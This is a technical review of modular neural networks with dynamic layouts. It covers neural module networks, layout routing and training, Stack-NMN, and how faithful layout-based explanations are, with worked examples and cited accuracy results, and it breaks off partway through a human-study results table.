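# Modular Neural Networks with Dynamic Layouts: Readable Decisions, Faithful Explanations and High-Stakes Prediction

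## What a modular network is and what it means to explain a decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs come close to the right ones. A modular neural network consists of smaller networks, called modules, each of which handles one part of a task. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, contrast modular systems, whose parts are relatively independent and can be combined in different ways, with monolithic systems, whose parts are tightly coupled. Work on modular networks goes back at least to the early 1990s and was partly inspired by the brain, whose regions specialise in different functions.

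Some modular networks choose which modules to use and how to connect them for each input. A person can then read this layout as an explanation of how the network reached its output. Such explanations are attractive in medicine or lending, where a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone and researchers disagree about whether opaque models should be used at all. However, the explanation may not match what the network actually computed, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

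### A small example

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which a network has to judge true or false of an image. Asking "Are all the dogs black?" comes to the same thing. The sentence corresponds to a short program:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
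```

The innermost modules of the program run first. Suppose the picture contains a black dog, a white dog and a black cat, and an object detector has drawn a box around each animal. The find module takes the word "dogs" and gives each box a probability of containing a dog, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. The filter module takes these probabilities and the word "black" and lowers the score of any box that does not contain a black dog, which leaves 0.93, 0.04 and 0.04. In its simplest version, the count module adds up each set of scores, giving 1.90 for the dogs and 1.01 for the black dogs. The equal module compares the two totals and outputs "false" because they differ by about one.

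A module is a sub-network with its own parameters that performs one step and can combine with others. (The adding version of count is a borderline case, since it has no parameters to learn.) The numbers that one module passes to the next are intermediate outputs. The layout is the choice of modules and the connections between them. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015), which introduced this family of networks, uses the word in this sense. A layout is dynamic if the system chooses it separately for each input. "Are there any cats?" needs a different and shorter layout, but it can reuse the find module with the same parameters and a different word.

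The find module passes filter a form of attention, which is a set of non-negative weights that determine how much each part of the input counts in a step. Attention weights usually sum to one. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), for instance, find spreads a total weight of one over the positions in an image. In the dog example, each box gets its own probability instead. This matters for counting, because weights that must sum to one have the same total whether the picture shows one dog or ten. Attention also works on the words of the question. The find module gets its instruction from a set of weights concentrated on "dogs".

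Routing means sending an input, or part of it, to some modules and not to others. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), uses the term "routing function" for the component that selects the modules. This function gives each available module a score, and the scores determine where the input goes. Engineers can fix the routing by hand if they know in advance which module suits which case, or they can let the network learn it during training.

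The dog program is a hard layout: each module is either in use or not. In a soft layout every module runs at every step, and the system blends the results by weights. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, built a question-answering network of this sort. If *w*ₘ is the weight of module *m* at some step and *o*ₘ is that module's result, the outcome of the step is

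Σₘ *w*ₘ · *o*ₘ, with Σₘ *w*ₘ = 1.

A person can still read a step as "find" if the find module has a weight of 0.95. If three different modules have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the arithmetic is still well defined, but a person can't read the step as a single operation.

Designers accept this loss because soft layouts can be trained directly by gradient descent, the standard method, which makes small changes to the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error. This works because a small change in a blending weight produces a small change in the error. An on-or-off choice provides no slope to follow, so hard layouts need other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which tries out choices and strengthens those that give good results. However, Ruder and colleagues note that running every module takes a lot of computation, while hard routing takes less and helps modules specialise.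 Some systems compromise by keeping only the few highest-scoring modules and blending those.

Learned routing can also fail through module collapse. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. If one module starts out slightly better than the rest, the router selects it more often. That module then gets more training and improves further, until the router selects hardly anything else. A collapsed network may still predict acceptably, but its layout is the same for every input, so the layout can't explain why one case came out differently from another.

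### Explaining an undivided network after the fact

An undivided network given the same picture and sentence turns both into long lists of numbers, mixes them through many layers, and outputs "false". No part of it is labelled "find" or "count". Ruder and colleagues report that ordinary training sometimes produces clusters of neurons that specialise, but they also cite evidence that networks tend not to reuse these clusters for similar sub-tasks.

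People usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for a finished model. One common method covers up parts of the picture in turn, records how far the model's score falls each time, and draws the result as a heat map. If both dogs light up, the network may be counting and comparing, but the map would fit equally well if it were searching for any dog that is not black, or had merely learned to output "false" when it detects white fur next to black fur. A picture with a grey patch over one dog may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall more because the patch is odd than because the dog matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to training that rewarded only good predictions and did nothing to tie the quantities in the explanation to the computation. The paper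 comes from Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models and so has a stake in this diagnosis, but the weaknesses the paper lists come from a wide body of earlier research.

A model is interpretable by design if its own structure serves as the explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The dog network meets this criterion because setting find's score for the white dog to zero can change the counts and therefore the verdict. Gao and colleagues list explicit division into modules as one of five approaches to interpretability by design, but they add that routing complicates training and can limit what the model can express.

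However, the criterion establishes only a module's position, not its function. For example, a module labelled "find" can be necessary for the output even if it doesn't locate the dogs it is meant to find.

### Readable, convincing, faithful

Writers on interpretable networks often fail to distinguish three claims about a layout: that people can read it, that people find it convincing, and that it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the network actually reached its output. The first is a claim about notation, the second about people, and the third about the network. The fact that a layout is readable or convincing is not evidence that it is faithful.

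Subramanian and colleagues give an example of a legible program in which a module did not do what its name suggests. The network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false, but its find module, which a reader would expect to mark every dog, had missed one. By their account, find had taken over part of filter's work. Training did not prevent this, because the network learned from end-task supervision, in which the only signal is whether the final answer is right, and many divisions of labour among the modules can lead to the same right answers. When Subramanian and colleagues checked module outputs systematically, they found mismatches in networks for text as well as images. Andreas and colleagues had made the same point in a footnote to their 2016 paper, writing that, unlike in formal semantics, "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown."

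It helps to treat a module's name as a hypothesis about what the module does. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes that an explanation of any part of a model consists of a claim about what the part does and evidence that the claim is accurate. A model is explainable if such an explanation exists, and explained only once somebody has supplied and verified it. The paper applies the same standard to how parts combine, since knowing that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure does not reveal whether the model adds or multiplies the two. A layout does well on this second requirement because its connections are visible, but the names of its modules remain unverified. The paper also points out that an explanation can be complete and accurate even when the model is wrong about the world, so a faithful explanation of a diagnosis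 does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

Plausibility is the standard term for how convincing an explanation is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it sharply from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

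Showing that people perform better with an explanation also doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no relation to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, and that models described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as any other. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as inherently explanatory until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

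### What counts as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and someone will always be able to find an input on which it deviates from the model. In practice, an explanation has to be faithful enough for its intended use.

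Their definition doesn't specify what counts as the "reasoning process". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways to specify it. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's internal values, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. For example, a network might look for a dog that is not black and output "false" if it detects one. The count-and-compare program gives the same verdict on every picture, so it is behaviourally faithful to this network. It is not explanatorily faithful, because no stage of the network holds the number of dogs. Someone relying on this explanation would expect errors in crowded pictures, where dogs might be miscounted, when the network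 is more likely to mistake a single grey dog in poor light for a black one.

For modular networks, the natural form of explanatory faithfulness is module-wise faithfulness, which Subramanian and colleagues define as the degree to which each module's output is what its name implies. They measure it against boxes and text spans that people have marked by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels in faithfulness tests because such labels reflect what the model *should* do. That concern is mostly harmless here, because the name "find[dogs]" already explains the module as finding dogs, and the marked boxes specify what that means. Still, a find module that does search for dogs but misses a blurred one scores worse on this measure, as would a module doing some other job.

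Madsen and colleagues turn faithfulness into two conditions that an engineer can check. The first, agreement, requires the scores in an explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If the explanation implies that erasing the white dog will change the model's score for "false" by Δ̂, and running the model on the altered picture changes it by Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for such interventions, for example by including pictures with blanked-out regions. Otherwise the test measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

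An explanation that passes both tests can still mislead through its labels. Madsen and colleagues describe an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Every prediction about the effect of changing the variable may come true even though the label leaves out gender. They call accuracy about effects causal faithfulness and accuracy of the human description semantic faithfulness. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also warn against labelling a model's parts without checking what those parts do. Semantic faithfulness is the greater concern for modular networks, because the connections between modules make many effects easy to predict, while the names come from people.

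Different measures can also disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for several common ones, including two that concern a selected part of the input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when that part is removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when everything else is removed, and a small fall is good. Take a picture with two white dogs and a model that gives "false" a score of 0.95. One explanation points to a single white dog, and another points to the word "black" in the sentence. Invented but reasonable numbers would run as follows:

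| Explanation points to | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one white dog | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| the word "black" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Comprehensiveness favours the word, while sufficiency favours the dog. Shanklin and colleagues think both measures can be right, because faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. In their view, an explanation has to be accurate, but what it has to be accurate about depends on the claim it makes and how someone will use it. Their proof covers explanations that score or select parts of the input. The reasoning extends fairly easily to layouts, since a layout can also be read as a claim about outputs, internal steps or the effects of interventions. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a modular network "is faithful"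 unless they know which test was used.

### Four questions for any modular network

1. Who gives the modules their meaning? In the dog example people chose the names, while end-task supervision alone determined what the modules learned to do. Designers can instead train a module directly on its own step, or restrict the data it receives, or leave modules unnamed and try to interpret them later.

2. Who chooses the layout? Andreas and colleagues derived it in 2015 from a grammatical analysis of the question, using fixed rules. In *Learning to Reason* (2017) a trained component predicts it. For their image experiments Subramanian and colleagues used programs that people had supplied, which removes one source of error and also one of the things a deployed system would have to get right.

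3. What passes between the modules? One probability per box is easy to inspect and leaves little room for anything else. A long list of unlabelled numbers can carry information that the layout does not mention, in which case a later module may be doing work that the reader credits to an earlier one.

4. How did anyone test faithfulness? The answer should include the definition in use, the inputs, and the interventions or reference labels. If the evidence consists of people's ratings, or of their improved performance with the explanation at hand, then the test measured plausibility or usefulness, and the faithfulness of the layout remains unknown.

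## Networks that assemble a new layout for each question

Between 2015 and 2017, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, built three question-answering networks with dynamic layouts. Training determined more of the layout in each successive network. In the 2015 network, a grammar parser and fixed rules determined the layout. In 2016, a small trained component ranked candidate layouts from the parser, and in 2017 a larger one generated the layout itself. The group tested all three mainly on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about pictures.

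### A parser fixes the layout

The 2015 network starts with the Stanford Parser, which works out which words in a sentence depend on which. Rules keep the part of the analysis around the question word and discard articles and auxiliary verbs, so "what color is the truck" becomes color(truck). The position of each word in this expression determines its module. The innermost words become attend modules, an early form of find, which mark regions of the picture. Words in the middle become modules that shift a marked region or combine two of them, and the outermost word becomes a module that produces the answer. Attend[dog] and attend[truck] are detectors with separate parameters.

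To test longer questions, Andreas and colleagues created SHAPES, a set of 15,616 pictures of coloured shapes with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The module network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an undivided network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When trained only on questions with smaller layouts, it answered 89.7% of the six-module questions correctly.

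Results were weaker on VQA, a collection of more than 200,000 images with questions and answers written by people. The modules alone reached 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a recurrent network (one that processes a sentence word by word) that was given only the question. The full system, which averages the modules' answer probabilities with those of such a network, reached 54.8%. The recurrent network learns regularities such as answering "brown" to questions about the colour of a bear. This improves accuracy, but the layout then describes only part of the computation. Someone who reads classify[color](attend[bear]) can't tell whether "brown" came from the picture or from the wording of the question.

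The parser was another weak point. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which leaves out the work day. Because the parser's rules were fixed, training on the right answers could not correct them.

### Ranking candidate layouts

The dynamic network of 2016 still uses the parser, but only to produce raw material. Rules turn each noun or verb into a find module, each proper name into a lookup module and each prepositional phrase into a relate module on top of a find. The system joins different subsets of these fragments into candidate layouts, usually between three and ten. For "What cities are in Georgia?", the part that picks out the cities is

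```
and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia]))
```

A small network gives each candidate layout *z* for a question *x* a score:

s(z|x) = aᵀσ(B·h(x) + C·f(z) + d)

Here *h*(*x*) is a numerical summary of the question, *f*(*z*) records which modules the layout contains, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and *a*, *B*, *C* and *d* are trained parameters. The system turns the scores into probabilities, draws one layout and runs it. It then adjusts that layout's probability according to how well the layout predicted the right answer, so nobody has to label the correct layout.

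The gains were modest. On VQA, Andreas and colleagues report 59.4% for the dynamic network and 58.7% for an improved version of the parser-based network. The gap was larger on a small set of questions about American geography, where the dynamic network scored 42.9% and the fixed one 35.7% on a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?" On VQA, a summary of the question still fed directly into the answer, so the layout didn't fully explain how the network reached it. Ranking the parser's candidate layouts also can't help when none of them is good.

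### Writing the layout from scratch

The network in *Learning to Reason* needs no parser after training. It treats choosing a layout as translating a sequence of words into a sequence of modules. A recurrent encoder reads the question and produces a vector *h*ᵢ for each word. A recurrent decoder then writes the module names one at a time. Each module comes after the modules that supply its inputs, an order known as reverse Polish notation. For example, the decoder writes count(filter(relocate(find()))) as find, relocate, filter, count. Each module takes a fixed number of inputs, so only one nested layout fits a given list.

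At each step *t* the decoder, whose current state is *h*ₜ, computes attention weights over the words of the question:

uₜᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂hₜ)

αₜᵢ = exp(uₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uₜⱼ)

The weights αₜᵢ have two uses. The decoder blends the encoder's vectors by these weights and uses the blend, together with its own state, to predict the next module. The same weights also supply that module's argument. If *w*ᵢ is the vector for word *i*, the module receives

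x_txt = Σᵢ αₜᵢ wᵢ

Because the argument changes with the weights, a single find module with one set of parameters replaces the separate detectors of 2015.

The probability of a whole layout *l* for a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its modules, each given the ones before it:

p(l|q) = Πₜ p(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, q)

To answer a new question, the system keeps several promising partial lists as it builds them, picks the most probable complete list, and connects the modules as that list specifies.

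### One question, module by module

Take the question "How many red things are right of the cube?" and a picture of four objects in a row. Suppose the decoder writes find, relocate, filter, count, with its word weights concentrated on "cube" for find, "right" for relocate and "red" for filter. The attention maps might then look like this, with invented numbers and one cell per object:

| Step | red sphere | grey cube | red cylinder | blue sphere |
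|---|---|---|---|---|
| find[cube] | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| relocate[right] | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| find[red], run inside filter | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| filter[red] | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The find module computes conv₂(conv₁(x_vis) ⊙ W·x_txt). Here x_vis holds the image features at each position, x_txt is the word vector, W is a trained matrix, and conv₁ and conv₂ are small filters that run over every position. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so the word vector determines which visual features count. As in the dog example, the resulting numbers need not sum to one.

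Relocate works the same way but has an extra factor, the sum of the image features weighted by the incoming map. On CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, these features include horizontal and vertical coordinates. Here the cube contributes most of the sum, so relocate receives the cube's approximate position and the word "right", and can mark the two objects to the cube's right.

Filter runs find again with the word "red" and takes the smaller of the two numbers in each cell. The blue sphere drops from 0.90 to 0.10 because it is not red, and the red sphere stays at 0.02 because it is on the wrong side. Count flattens the map into a list, appends its largest and smallest values, and multiplies the result by a trained matrix to get a score for each possible answer. If "zero", "one" and "two" score 0.3, 2.4 and 0.8 and all other scores are low enough to ignore, "one" has a probability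 of about 0.76. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, which is about 0.28 if the right answer is "one".

Other questions use other modules. The and module takes the smaller of two maps' numbers in each cell, as filter does, and the or module takes the larger. The exist module has the same form as count. The more, less and eq_count modules compare two maps. The describe and compare modules use the image features in the marked regions to name or compare properties such as colour.

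A module can also put weight on a word that belongs to a later step. In one CLEVR question, a find module that had to locate a "metallic red thing" also put weight on "right". *Learning to Reason* suggests that this extra weight, which the module names do not show, focused the search on the left half of the picture, because a later module would look to the right of whatever find had marked.

### Training a choice that has no slope

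Gradient descent can improve every calculation in the table but not the choice of modules, as with any hard layout. Slightly raising the probability of relocate doesn't change the answer a given layout produces, so the loss stays the same until the decoder picks a different module, and then it jumps.

The solution is to minimise the average loss over all the layouts the decoder might pick:

L(θ) = E[L̃(θ, l)], with l drawn from p(l|q; θ)

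Here θ is the set of all parameters and L̃ is the loss from the answer. Suppose the decoder gives the layout above a probability of 0.6 and a shorter one, which omits relocate, a probability of 0.4. If their losses are 0.28 and 1.50, the average loss is 0.768. Moving 0.01 of probability to the better layout lowers the average to 0.756, so the average has a slope with respect to the probabilities, even though the choice of a layout has none.

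There are far too many layouts to run them all. However, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which allows the gradient of the average loss to take this form:

∇L = E[L̃ · ∇log p(l|q) + ∇L̃]

The system can estimate this gradient by sampling layouts, and *Learning to Reason* samples one per question. This is the policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning. The second term trains the modules in the usual way, and the first makes a layout less likely in proportion to its loss. To reduce noise, the system subtracts a running average of recent losses from L̃ in the first term. If that average is 0.77, the layout with a loss of 0.28 becomes more likely and the one with a loss of 1.50 less likely.

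This method is hard to train at first. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a similar system developed at the same time. The component that writes layouts has to find the right one before the modules have learned any particular function, while the modules have to produce right answers from layouts that may not match the question. As a result, a good layout can produce a wrong answer early in training.

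Imitation avoids this. Each question in CLEVR comes with the exact program that produces its answer, and hand-written rules convert these programs into "expert" layouts. In the first stage of training, the system minimises −log p(lₑ|q), where *l*ₑ is the expert layout, plus the loss on the answer this layout produces. This stage needs no sampling, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system. The second stage drops the expert layouts and continues with the policy gradient, so the decoder can find better ones.

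### What the accuracy figures show

CLEVR contains 100,000 images and 853,554 questions, many of which need long chains of steps. *Learning to Reason* reports these percentages of correct answers on its test set:

| Training | All questions | Naming a colour | Comparing two sizes | Comparing two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient from scratch | 69.0 | 74.0 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| Imitation only | 78.9 | 80.2 | 89.4 | 52.5 |
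| Imitation, then policy gradient | 83.7 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| 2015 modules with expert layouts | 72.1 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 74.4 |

Without example layouts, the network did about as well as the best undivided network it was compared with, which scored 68.5%. It fell short mostly on questions that compare a property of two objects, where it scored about 50%, no better than guessing between yes and no, although it could often name the colour or size of a single object. Imitating example layouts raised its scores on three of the four kinds of comparison to between 85% and 90%. This suggests that the modules could learn the necessary steps, but that the search had failed to find layouts that combined them properly.

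The expert layouts were not ideal either. Accuracy on questions that compare colours stayed near chance after the decoder was trained to imitate these layouts, and rose to 82.8% only once it could depart from them. In one case, the decoder added a filter that removed attention from empty background before the comparison.

How much training depends on example layouts also varies by task. On SHAPES, where the questions are short and few, training from scratch reached 96.2% accuracy and imitation reached 100%. On VQA, where a parser supplied the expert layouts during training, the full procedure reached 64.9%, only slightly better than the 64.7% reached by a strong non-modular system with the same image features.

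Johnson and colleagues measured how many example programs their system needed to learn to answer CLEVR questions. It scored 88.6% with 9,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 96.9% with all 700,000, while people scored 92.6%. These figures are higher than those in *Learning to Reason*, but the two systems also differ in their modules and image features. The 18,000 examples covered at most 4% of the distinct programs in CLEVR, so the system had not simply memorised them. After training on short questions only, it correctly answered 95.9% of short questions but 55.3% of long ones, while an undivided network correctly answered 64.3% of the long ones. The layouts it wrote for long questions often referred to the right objects but left out steps.

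### New combinations of familiar words

Someone who understands the words "violin", "car" and "under" can judge whether a violin is under a car without having seen one there. Researchers call this ability systematic generalisation, and a network that reuses modules ought to be good at it. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a deliberately simple task called SQOOP. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, and the test uses all the other pairs.

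They built networks from three modules, one for each character and one for the relation, and varied only the connections. In a tree layout, the two character modules process the picture separately and pass their results to the relation module. In a chain, the picture goes through the first character's module, then the second's, then the relation's. The tree solved the hardest version almost perfectly, while the chain performed barely above chance on it and still failed when each character had 18 training partners. The chain learned the task easily when training included every pair, so a network with a poor layout can score well on ordinary tests and still fail on unfamiliar combinations. Two undivided networks, MAC and FiLM, got 14% and 35% of the hardest questions wrong.

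Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain. With only two options they could compute the exact average over layouts, so sampling noise can't explain the failures. These are the results for the hardest version, with two designs of module:

| Module design | Initial probability of tree | Final probability of tree | Test errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 |
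| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

Training mostly kept whichever layout it started with. This is probably because each character had only one partner, so either layout could fit the training questions and the loss did not favour the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even a starting probability of 0.1 is generous, because a realistic task has far more than two possible layouts.

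The Residual network that started at 0.5 made few errors even though it never converged on one layout. On its own, its tree was right about 99% of the time and its chain about 60%. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and has a weight of 0.56, it contributes 0.55 to that answer's probability in the blend, which is enough for the right answer to win whatever the chain outputs. Good accuracy on new combinations therefore doesn't prove that the network has converged on the layout that makes it work.

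Learning the modules' arguments caused similar trouble. When the tree was fixed and the attention over the question words was learned, the error rate on the hardest version averaged 27%. When each character had a second partner, nine runs out of ten succeeded almost perfectly. In many of these successful runs, no module focused clearly on one of the two characters, so the word weights were still a poor guide to what each module was doing.

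Even with the correct layout, a network can perform poorly when familiar features appear in new combinations. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, supplied correct layouts for a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Accuracy fell from 98.0% on familiar combinations to 73.2% on new ones. Johnson and colleagues had seen a similar drop and suggested that if red cubes never occur in training, nothing teaches the network that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. When D'Amario and colleagues gave groups of related steps their own image-processing networks, accuracy rose to 77.3% on new combinations but fell to 94.4% on familiar ones. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, make the more general point that the architecture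 guarantees that modules can be combined, but not that they specialise.

Later work needed far fewer example layouts. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, borrowed an idea from research on how languages evolve. They repeatedly replaced the component that writes layouts with an untrained one, which they trained briefly on its predecessor's output. Regular patterns are quicker to learn than arbitrary ones, so the layouts became more systematic with each generation. With 100 example layouts, the method reached 96.4% on CLEVR.

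It did worse on *CLOSURE* (2019), a test that combines familiar CLEVR phrases in new ways. Accuracy exceeded 90% on some types of question but stayed below 50% on others, including some that join two descriptions with "or". Vani and colleagues also found that learning layouts for visual questions without any examples was still infeasible, because the layouts and modules were too hard to optimise together.

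## Stack-NMN: blended layouts and a test of what people understand

The network in *Learning to Reason* used hard layouts, so it needed expert layouts and policy-gradient training to do well. In 2018, Hu and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, switched to soft layouts, which blend the results of all the modules. Their Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN) can learn from the right answers alone. They also tested whether the layouts helped people understand the network. They knew of no earlier paper that had tested this with people, though earlier papers had described modular networks as interpretable.

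### The controller and the stack

A recurrent encoder reads the question in both directions and produces a vector *h*ₛ for each word *s*. At each step *t*, a component called the controller combines a summary of the question with the previous step's instruction to form a vector *u*ₜ. It then computes one set of weights over the modules and another over the words:

w = softmax(MLP(uₜ))

aₜₛ = softmax(W₃(uₜ ⊙ hₛ)), cₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ hₛ

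Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, MLP is a small trained network, and *W*₃ is a trained matrix. The vector *c*ₜ is the instruction for that step, and every module receives it.

Most of the nine modules come from *Learning to Reason*, with relocate renamed to transform. A single answer module replaces count, exist and describe, and a single compare module handles all comparisons. A no-op module, which does nothing, pads short layouts to a fixed number of steps.

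The compare module needs two attention maps from different steps, so the network has to store maps somewhere. It uses a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. The stack has slots *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each holding one map, and a pointer *p*, a list of numbers with a one for the top slot and zeros elsewhere. To push a map *z*, the network moves the pointer up one slot and writes

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + z·pᵢ

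To pop a map, the model reads Σᵢ *A*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and moves the pointer down. These operations use only multiplication and addition, so gradients can pass through them during training.

Each module *m* runs on its own copy of the stack and leaves behind a changed copy (*A*ₘ, *p*ₘ). The network then blends the copies:

A′ = Σₘ wₘAₘ

p′ = softmax(Σₘ wₘpₘ)

The softmax in the second line is meant to keep the pointer close to a single slot. The published formula doesn't do this, because it turns (0, 1, 0) into about (0.21, 0.58, 0.21). Its inputs need to be multiplied by a large constant first, as the example below assumes. To get the final answer scores, the model multiplies each output of the answer and compare modules by that module's weight at that step, then adds up the results over all steps.

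### One step with numbers

Suppose the question is again "How many red things are right of the cube?", with the same four objects, and find has marked the cube in the first step. The map from find is in slot 2, above the uniform map that every stack starts with. In the second step, the controller gives transform a weight of 0.95 and find a weight of 0.05, with the instruction concentrated on "right".

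Transform pops the cube's map and pushes a map of the objects to the right of the cube, so its pointer ends at slot 2. Find takes no input. It leaves the cube's map in slot 2 and pushes a new map into slot 3. With invented numbers, slot 2 then looks like this:

| Contents of slot 2 | red sphere | grey cube | red cylinder | blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transform's copy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
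| find's copy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| blend with weights 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| blend with spread-out weights | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The blended pointer is (0, 0.95, 0.05), which the softmax sharpens to slot 2, so the next module receives the third row. That row is almost the same as transform's own result. Reading the step as "transform[right]" is accurate enough.

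The last row shows the same step with weights of 0.40 for transform, 0.35 for find and 0.25 for no-op. No-op also leaves the cube's map in place, so the old map makes up 60% of the blend. The pointer still settles on slot 2. The paper's diagrams show only the module with the largest weight, so a reader would see "transform[right]". But the strongest mark in the blended map is on the cube itself, and no hard layout would produce this map.

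The answer isn't a weighted vote among several hard layouts either. If filter[red] runs next and gives the blue sphere 0.10 for redness, it passes on the smaller of 0.39 and 0.10, which is 0.10. Filtering the two original maps separately and then averaging the results would give 0.07.

### How sharp the weights are after training

In practice, the trained model usually put nearly all the weight on one module at each step. On CLEVR, the average entropy of the weights, a measure of their spread, corresponded to more than 98% of the weight on one module when Hu and colleagues trained the model without expert layouts, and more than 99.99% when they trained it with expert layouts. Because these figures are based on averages, some steps may still split the weight between modules.

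Hu and colleagues also forced a hard layout on the trained network by giving the highest-weighted module all the weight. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, to 90.0% without expert layouts and 94.8% with them. They concluded that the network works much like earlier modular networks. But without expert layouts, removing the small weights turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 3% of questions, so the displayed layout leaves out weights that affected those answers. The test also fails Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, because the network was never trained with fully hard weights. Some of the lost accuracy may come from giving later modules unfamiliar input.

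Blending greatly reduced the need for expert layouts. Stack-NMN answered 96.5% of CLEVR questions correctly with expert layouts and 93.0% without them. Without them, the network in *Learning to Reason* answered only 69.0% correctly, and the system of Johnson and colleagues failed to converge. On VQA, Stack-NMN scored 65.5% without expert layouts, slightly above the 64.9% that *Learning to Reason* reached with them.

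### The human study

Hu and colleagues compared two versions of Stack-NMN, one trained with expert layouts and one without, to MAC, one of the undivided networks that Bahdanau and colleagues tested. MAC also works in steps and computes attention over the words and the picture at each step, but it uses the same unit every time, so it has no module names to display.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example. The paper doesn't give the number of workers. In the first part, workers saw 200 examples from each network, with the attention at each step and the final answer. They rated how well they could understand the reasoning, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear).

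The second part used 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each network. Workers saw the steps but not the answer, and judged whether the network had answered correctly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hu and colleagues call this task forward prediction, although workers didn't have to say what the answer would be.

| Network | Average clarity | Success or failure judged correctly (95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR |
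|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
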